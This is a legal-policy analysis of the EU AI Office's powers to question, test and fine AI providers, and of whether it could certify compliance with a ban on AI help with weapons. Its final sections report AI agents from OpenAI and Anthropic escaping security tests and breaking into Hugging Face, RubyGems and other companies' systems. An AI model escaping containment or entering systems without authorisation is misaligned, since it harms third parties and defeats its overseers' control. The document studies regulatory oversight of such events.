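# The EU AI Office's powers to question, test and fine AI developers, and whether it could certify compliance with bans on AI weapons assistance

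## The AI Office and the question of certification

If states agreed to ban AI systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks, someone would have to certify credibly whether developers and the states that host them were complying. Developers are unreliable judges of their own compliance because they want to sell their models. Their home governments are arguably little better, since a government may want the industry, or even the banned capability, for itself. Rival states would therefore discount its assurances.

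The European AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence). It already has legal powers to demand documents from developers, test their models, order changes and propose fines. These powers were not designed to verify an arms control agreement, and the Act does not ban AI help with weapons, but it does cover related risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and to cyber offence. Under the Act, a provider is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name.

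### What kind of body the AI Office is

In law, the AI Office is a "function" of the European Commission rather than an agency with its own statute. Point 47 of the Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines that function as helping to implement the AI rules and monitor AI systems and models. Every reference in the Act to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. A function has no legal personality, so the Office cannot sign an agreement or appear in court, and any demand for access or fine that a provider receives legally comes from the Commission.

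The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the Office within the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy, and put it under that department's annual management plan. The Office is therefore only as independent as the Commission. Article 7 gives it a role in carrying out international agreements on AI rules. A recital leaves foreign and security policy with the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, so an agreement on AI and weapons would be awkward to assign because it would concern both bodies.

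The July 2026 amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), did not change this definition. They widened the Office's supervision of AI systems, the finished products that people use, as opposed to the models inside them. The Commission already had exclusive competence over the models. Article 88 of the text that the Council of the EU adopted in 2024 reserves supervision and enforcement to the Commission and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. A national authority that wants a model investigated has to ask the Commission. This is convenient for anyone hoping to rely on the results, since the EU market has one examiner of models instead of 27.

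The AI Board also has a say, but it does not decide. It consists of one representative per member state, one of whom chairs it. The Office attends without a vote and runs the secretariat. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Act gives the Board no veto. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) reports that researchers see the Board's tasks as limited to advice and coordination.

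The scientific panel is a group of 60 experts selected by the Commission. They must be independent of every AI provider, publish a declaration of interests, and neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a guide to the Act, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The Commission decides whether to open a case and what to conclude from it.

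### Models, systemic risk and the dates

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Marcelin gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

A systemic risk is defined by three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.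 The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

The phrase "of any given moment" matters for a weapons ban because it means the definition measures a model mainly against its contemporaries. A ban would presumably need a fixed threshold, e.g. whether a model gives an untrained person real help in making a pathogen. A model that meets that threshold would still meet it after better models have overtaken it. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent impact, which reduces the mismatch between the relative standard and a fixed one but does not remove it.

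The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

### Certification, and its absence from the rules on models

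In certification, an outside body states that the organisation it examined meets a stated requirement, and third parties can rely on that statement. A company's own assurance does not qualify, however thorough the work behind it. Nor does a general verdict that a model is "safe", because it names no requirement that a second examiner could check. A confidential finding, even an accurate one, cannot serve as certification for a government that cannot see it.

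People often confuse certification with testing, licensing and supervision. Testing measures how many of a set of questions a model answers under particular conditions, but someone must still judge whether the result is good enough. Licensing gives a company the permission it needs to sell. Supervision is a continuing relationship in which an authority watches a company, asks questions and steps in when something looks wrong. If a regulator has taken no action against a developer, that is ambiguous evidence of compliance, because the regulator may have looked hard and found nothing, or may not have looked.

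The Act has no general definition of certification, but point 21 of the European Commission's list of definitions includes it, with testing and inspection, in the work of an outside assessor. This work falls under the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as certain safety components of regulated products. For some of these systems, a "notified body", an assessor independent of the provider, examines the system before it goes on sale. It can issue a certificate and later suspend or withdraw it, in which case it must tell the other notified bodies. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. The provider also puts the CE marking on the product, followed by the notified body's number if one took part, so buyers can check for both on the label without knowing anything about AI.

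According to a recital to the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the outside assessors known as notified bodies currently cover only AI in products under existing EU safety law and biometric systems. For other sensitive uses, the provider assesses its own system and signs its own declaration, which is not certification in the strict sense. The amendments also make the Commission responsible for assessing systems before market entry when they are under the Office's supervision and need a third-party check. This is the closest the Office comes to being a certifier, but the assessment covers the system, not the underlying model.

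Under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, nobody issues a certificate and no provider needs approval before release. A provider whose model meets the conditions for high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks, and one from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. Neither step requires the provider to wait for an answer. The law's history partly explains why these rules differ from the Act's conformity assessments. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the assessments follow the pattern of older EU product safety law, while lawmakers added the rules on models later in the negotiations as a separate framework, with a voluntary code of practice to supply the detail.

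Several documents that do exist for models could pass for certificates at a distance:

- The Code of Practice of 2025 lets providers show how they meet their duties. Signing it creates no presumption that they do. The July 2026 amendments even removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal implementing act, on the ground that their legal effect is limited.
- The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. A place on the list means that a model is powerful, and is no comment on its safeguards.
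- The EU representative of a foreign provider has a mandate to verify that the provider has fulfilled its duties, and must resign and inform the Office if it believes otherwise. But the provider chooses the representative.
- The Commission can make a provider's promises binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition cases that end in commitments without a formal finding of infringement.

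The last of these has the most legal weight, but it confirms only that a case has closed, not that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon. The drafters could have gone further, as they did for AI systems that go through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial before market entry. The provider of such a system can ask the authority for written proof of what it successfully carried out in the sandbox, and other authorities must take that proof "positively into account". Providers of models cannot ask for equivalent proof.

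What the Office can produce is supervisory findings: answers from providers, results of evaluations, decisions that order a measure or impose a fine. The question is how much of a certificate's work these could do. They have one real advantage over a certificate, which describes a thing as it stood on the day of the examination. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes AI systems and models have clear boundaries at release and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that the assumption becomes brittle for AI agents, i.e. systems that pursue goals over long stretches with little human oversight. A supervisor can come back and look again. (Whether it will is another matter; Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that intermittent oversight is enough for agents.)

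The Office's powers over models apply to providers. It has no power to question a foreign government about what that government does with a model or allows on its territory, so even with better findings, any conclusion about a host state would be an inference from the conduct of that state's companies.

### National institutes and three tests

The obvious alternative to the Office is a national body for testing advanced AI, often called an AI safety or AI security institute. These institutes are distinct from the authorities that each member state must designate under the AI Act to police AI systems on its own market. Those authorities have been slow to appear, and Marcelin counted eight listed national contact points out of 27 in March 2026. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation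 and Science, which, according to Christoph, is developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. An institute answers to one government, while the Office answers to an institution that serves 27, a difference that may or may not matter to a sceptical outsider.

A body that certifies compliance must be able to detect violations, act on them, and convince others that its findings are reliable. Detection requires access to the model and the developer's records, and people who can recognise a dangerous answer. Without powers of compulsion, the body depends on the developer's goodwill, and violations it finds may continue. Legal powers do less to make its findings credible. Credibility depends on who chose the experts, how much of the evidence outsiders can see, and whether the body would have reported an unwelcome result. Christoph makes the related point that regulators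 abroad can build on the EU's work if it yields "useful, portable compliance information", but gain nothing if it yields paperwork.

Passing one of these tests can make it harder for a body to pass another. Developers share trade secrets more readily when they are promised confidentiality, and the Act protects the confidentiality of the documentation they hand over. But that protection also keeps the evidence from the foreign governments that would have to believe the result. Similarly, the power to fine lets the Office insist on an answer, but it may also make a developer's lawyers more careful about what the answer contains than they would be with an institute that can only ask.

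## Which models and which risks the Office can reach

The Office can only detect violations in models that the AI Act covers. It has the most power over general-purpose models with systemic risk, because only their providers are legally required to test for dangers such as help with weapons. Whether a model belongs to this class depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it.

The model must first count as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, i.e. single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Models that can only do a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, are excluded even if they meet these criteria. In exceptional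 cases, a model that doesn't meet them can still count if it is general enough. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

A general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law uses training compute as a proxy. The European Commission's *Article 51* (official online text as of late July 2026) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies were developing models in this class.

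Developers allocate computing power in advance, so they know early whether a model will exceed the compute threshold. Under the guidelines, they should estimate the total before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. The Office should therefore learn of a powerful model before anyone can test it. The notification gives the amount of compute and how the provider estimated it, but need not cover what the model can do unless the provider wants to contest the classification.

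A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, so filters that block questions about pathogens do not exempt a model. This helps a weapons ban, since users can sometimes get around filters.

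However, a provider can argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. That standard rises as the best models improve, so by 2028 this argument might succeed for a model as capable as the best ones of 2026.

The Commission would have to fall back on designating such a model. *Article 52* of the Act allows it to do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include capability evaluations, number of users and access to tools. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give it the required notice. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

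Critics doubt that the training-compute threshold picks out the right models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that advances in reinforcement learning and computing efficiency let developers get more capability from less compute. They also see no clear reason why a risk should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. Their examples are manipulation, discrimination and false outputs, but the objection seems at least as strong for weapons, because a working protocol for making a nerve agent is equally dangerous whichever model supplies it.

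### A training-compute estimate

Take a hypothetical language model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). For large models of the standard "dense transformer" design, the guidelines accept this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The factor of six reflects roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training process works out how to correct it. The estimate is then:

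6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just over the threshold, so the provider must notify. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption would not apply.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, a common chip, and assume 50% utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

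When providers calculate a model's total training computation, they must count fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, including data they later discard. They need not count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a parent model used in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can therefore have abilities that took far more computation to create than its total includes.

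The guidelines also allow an error margin of 30% around the reported figure, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10^25. This seems tolerable for deciding who has to file paperwork, but such a rough estimate would be a weak basis for assuring a rival state that no model above some limit exists, especially as it comes from the provider.

### What providers in this class must do

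Article 55 adds four duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out in plain terms:

- Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
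- They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

Open-source models have no exemption from these duties if they pose systemic risk.

Under the guidelines, providers have to report an incident only if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, such as someone stealing a model's parameters or the model itself copying them out, or a malfunction or event that leads to one of the harms on the Act's list, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model gives a stranger a usable recipe for a toxin and the stranger does nothing with it, the provider probably has nothing to report, even though the answer alone would presumably violate a ban on weapons assistance.

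The words "at EU level" could also cause problems for a certifier. The restriction hardly matters for a pathogen, which could spread into the EU from elsewhere. But a cyberattack on a distant country's power grid might not threaten the EU at all, and that country's government might reasonably ask whether anyone had checked for the risk to it.

### Weapons risks in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not mention weapons. Recital 110 does, listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and offensive cyber capabilities among the possible systemic risks, but a recital explains a law and creates no duty of its own. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation.

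The Code describes the first of these in terms close to what a ban would need. It covers models that enable attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact they can achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example through automated discovery of software flaws. In both cases the concern is uplift, the ability a person gains from a model compared with having no such model. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. Most of the EU's rules on AI help with weapons are therefore in the Code, which companies can decline to sign.

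Even for signatories, neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on uplift. Each provider writes its own safety framework, defining tiers of risk, usually by what the model can do, and explaining which tiers it considers acceptable. It then tests the model and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria. The provider may have an outside organisation do some of the testing, but it still sets the criteria itself.

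One company might treat a model as unacceptable once it helps a biology student reproduce a known pathogen, while another might do so only once it helps an expert design a new one. Both could test honestly, stay below their own limits and comply with the Code, even if the second company's model gave the student the help that the first company considers unacceptable. A foreign government would therefore learn little about either company from an accurate finding that both complied, unless it had also read their two frameworks.

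The Office could challenge a provider's criteria as too lax, because the Code calls for appropriate criteria and a justification of them, and the duty to mitigate risk in Article 55 applies regardless of what the provider's framework contains. But the Office would have to rely on expert judgement about what is adequate, and the provider could answer with experts of its own. With a fixed limit, the dispute would be over whether the model exceeded it, which would be easier to settle.

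For a ban, the Office could attest that a provider had set a limit, tested against it and respected it, but not that the model gives no prohibited help, because EU law does not define prohibited help. States that wanted more could agree on one criterion for uplift and ask all providers to adopt it in their frameworks, probably without amending the Act. The Act also provides for harmonised technical standards, and one of these could contain a common limit. Unlike the Code, such a standard would give providers who follow it a presumption of compliance.

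### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) carries the official list of signatories. In September 2026 the position was as follows:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
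| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others |

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it would hold back innovation, and accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta had still not signed a year later, Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

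The number of signatories is a poor guide to coverage, because many are small companies and the safety chapter matters only for providers of the most advanced models. xAI's partial signature is as useful for a weapons ban as a full one, since the chapters it left out concern transparency and copyright. Meta and the large Chinese developers have not signed, which is a more serious gap.

Companies that have not signed the Code still have to obey the Act if they place models on the EU market. The European Commission expects them to show how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's point by point. It warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Office might therefore learn more about a company that refused to sign than about one that signed, but the information would be harder to compare because the company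 would not have followed the Code's structure.

### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells a model to the public and also to a defence ministry, it keeps its duties for the model, but the targeting or intelligence product that the ministry builds on it is outside the Act. A model that a developer trains solely for a ministry is a harder case. The exclusion refers to AI systems and not to models, so one could argue that the model is covered even though everything built on it is exempt. In practice, the member state would invoke its powers over national security, and the Commission would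 probably have little success enforcing the Act.

The Office's inability to examine military models weakens the case for certification more than any other gap. States have run the largest chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and a government that wanted AI help with one would presumably give the work to its military or to a contractor under secrecy rules. The Office could examine the public version of a model in detail and learn nothing about the version used by a defence ministry, so its findings could cover the civilian market at most.

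### Research and models not yet on the market

The definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models and prototypes. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) also keeps them outside the Act as a whole until they reach the market. Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

This seems to conflict with the guidelines, under which a model's life begins at the start of the main training run and the provider must assess and mitigate its risks from then on. The two can be reconciled if the duties depend on the developer's plans, so that a developer that plans to sell a model in the EU has duties from the start of training, while one that trains a model purely for research has none. But plans can change, and outsiders have little means of checking them. A laboratory could keep its most dangerous model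 in the research category for as long as it liked. These limits of the Act came into dispute in summer 2026, after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Developers can also avoid the Act by keeping their models off the EU market. If a company outside the EU clearly rules out the use of its model on that market, and another company builds it into a product sold there anyway, the European Commission treats the second company as the provider. The original developer has no duties under the Act. A state-backed developer outside the EU that sells only in its own country would also be beyond the Office's reach.

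### Models used only inside a company

An AI company may keep its best model for its own staff. The guidelines still treat the model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If a company has an unreleased model write most of the code for its public chatbot, that use looks essential to the product, and the Act would seem to apply. If the company uses the same model only to plan experiments for its next model, the link to a product or service is much weaker.

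Recital 97 exempts purely internal use of the second kind, but the European Commission has pointed out that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, the most capable internal models are covered however the company uses them. The counterargument is that the Act places its duties on "providers", defined as those who place a model on the market. A recital can help a court interpret that definition but cannot replace it. Until a court rules, a company that refused the Office access to a purely internal model would have a reasonable legal case.

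### Modified models

Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove its safeguards or add specialist knowledge. The European Commission regards that person as a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model, and its indicator is whether the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, many times more than it takes to train a model to stop refusing questions. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

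The original provider remains responsible for its own model and should account for tampering by others in its risk assessment. But the person who produced the dangerous version will normally have no obligations to the Office. That person would be an obvious target of a ban that applied to everyone who develops such a model.

### Specialised biological models

Some of the tools most relevant to biological weapons do not use human language. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its biological function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The larger versions, with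 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the company's servers, with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that they based these judgements on the model's documentation, without laboratory measurements. They also cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. ESM3 could therefore plausibly provide serious uplift, but this is unproven.

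Their legal argument does not depend on settling that question. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk only if it is general-purpose. The Act is ambiguous about ESM3: one recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, while another gives text, audio, images and video as the typical outputs. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission should consider when designating a model. But the guidelines list the ability to generate language as a criterion, and their examples of models outside the rules include ones trained only for chess or for modelling physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 falls into a blind spot that the guidelines do not clearly resolve.

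That conclusion is a little too strong. The paper does not discuss paragraph 20 of the guidelines, which contains the exception for models that fail the rule of thumb but are still general. The chess and physical-systems examples are also conditional, since those models are out of scope if they can only do a narrow set of tasks. The Commission could therefore decide, under the current guidelines, that designing proteins, predicting their structure and annotating their function are a wide range of distinct tasks. This seems unlikely, because the Commission also states in the guidelines that no modality other than language gives a model such a wide range of capabilities.

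The paper's compute figure also needs correcting. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, with 771 billion tokens of training data, and concludes that even this version is ten times over the general-purpose threshold. The Commission's formula gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through its training data to reach the paper's compute figure. The 98-billion-parameter version would have needed only two or three, so the figure probably belongs to that version. If so, the small model, which is freely downloadable and worries Qureshi and colleagues most, fails the rule of thumb on compute as well as on language. Even the largest version used only about a tenth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, so it would be classed as a systemic-risk model only if the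 Commission designated it.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. Without needing anyone else's consent, the Commission could designate ESM3 under a broad reading of "general-purpose", or revise its guidelines to recognise generality within a specialised field. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can be classed as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, which would be more robust but slower. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods, though export controls would not stop misuse inside the EU.

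The guidelines count computer code as text, so a specialised hacking model would meet the language condition and could be excluded only for being too small or too narrow. Under the current rules, the Office is therefore somewhat better placed to examine AI help with cyberattacks than the protein-design tools that a ban on biological weapons assistance would also have to cover.

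## Requests for information and the first round of August 2026

Once a model falls under the Act, the Office will usually start by asking its provider for documents. Before August 2026, it could not require providers to answer. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that answering would become mandatory once the Office's full powers took effect.

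### What the Commission may ask, and whom

The European Commission's *Article 91* (official text as of late July 2026) lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act already obliges a provider to keep, including details of how it trained and tested the model, and any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission could not use this power to ask questions that served only a weapons agreement and had no bearing on the Act. Most questions about weapons risks would probably be allowed, because Article 55 obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks.

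The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs information for its own tasks. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not fix the length of that deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, lets a provider ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation.

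The provider or its EU representative must answer a request for information under Article 91. The provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong or leaves something out. Article 91 doesn't require anyone else to answer, such as the cloud company that hosts the model or an outside laboratory that tested it. This is a weakness for a certifier, because they are best placed to contradict the provider. The article also gives the Commission no right to search the provider's offices for documents.

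### Whether a company can ignore the first letter

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". The phrase is familiar from EU competition law, where a company can leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. A company that received a "simple request" under the AI Act might therefore assume that it could safely ignore it.

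Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence for the AI Act. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a new request, and after that the company risks a fine.

The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently ignoring a first request for information, without having to send a second. Article 91 has only one type of request, and the European Commission's *Article 101* lists failure to comply with it as a ground for a fine, alongside incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

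A provider could object that the letter only has to warn of fines for bad answers, so a company that didn't reply was never warned. On that reading, silence would be safer than a careless reply. The objection seems weak because Article 101 is public and unambiguous, but it gives the Commission a reason to send a second letter with an explicit warning before it fines anyone. Euractiv is probably right about what the Commission would do in practice, though the law doesn't require it.

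Even a fine after a single letter would take time, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations.

A provider that gives a false answer can be fined for it years later. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each new request for information in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

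Companies' incentives to comply are weaker than the Office's powers, however. The maximum fine for not answering a request is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules on models (3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher). A company whose documents would prove a serious breach therefore gains little by handing them over, unless it expects the Office to find out anyway.

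### The letters of 24 August

The Commission sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office. This fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv, published on 26 August, that the Commission had first used its new powers that week.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published little or nothing. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

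The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing their models, and how they protect the physical infrastructure the models run on. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company that received no request had satisfied the Office or had just talked to it more.

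Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports a slightly different account from a Commission spokesman, in which more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. This could mean that all of them had to answer safety questions. Euractiv's division between the two groups seems more likely, since it comes from an interview with the commissioner and matches Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55.

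Virkkunen described no questions about biological or chemical weapons, though the Article 55 questions may have touched on them. The answers would still be useful for a ban. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, so a developer that can't prevent theft can't promise much about who gets help from it. External evaluators might notice that a provider has understated what its model can do, but only if they have enough access.

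Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any replies by early December 2026.

### Break-ins during tests in summer 2026

The security questions followed a series of incidents in which AI models entered outside systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems, also during cybersecurity tests.

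Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the hacks before telling the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in Foo. The officials expected more information and were considering whether to follow up formally.

OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Office as an incident under the Act. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's agents had entered RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI says that its agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that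 they had tried to exploit security flaws. Independent security researchers made the incident public in September.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, but she named no companies. On 9 October, she had told the scientific panel that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under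 human direction’* (2026).

These subjects closely match those of the August round, so the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may be letters from that round that became public in October. A request doesn't mean that the Commission has opened formal proceedings, because the procedural rules let it ask questions before doing so. The Commission had not announced any finding against either company when Euronews published its report.

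### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has any power over these events. The models were still in testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is a stretch to argue that a company has put an escaped agent into service.

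The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", a position it also takes in its guidelines. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the legal powers exist and that the Office mainly lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

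An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." On this account, the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The two versions are hard to reconcile. If a provider must manage risks from the start of training, a company with poor containment breaks the law before anything escapes, regardless of the effect on the market. If the Commission can act only after an escape, the law gives it no way to prevent one. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He thinks the question is difficult because the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market.

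The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to collect data. An agent that accidentally escapes into another company's servers is clearly in real-world conditions, but its escape is hard to describe as such a trial.

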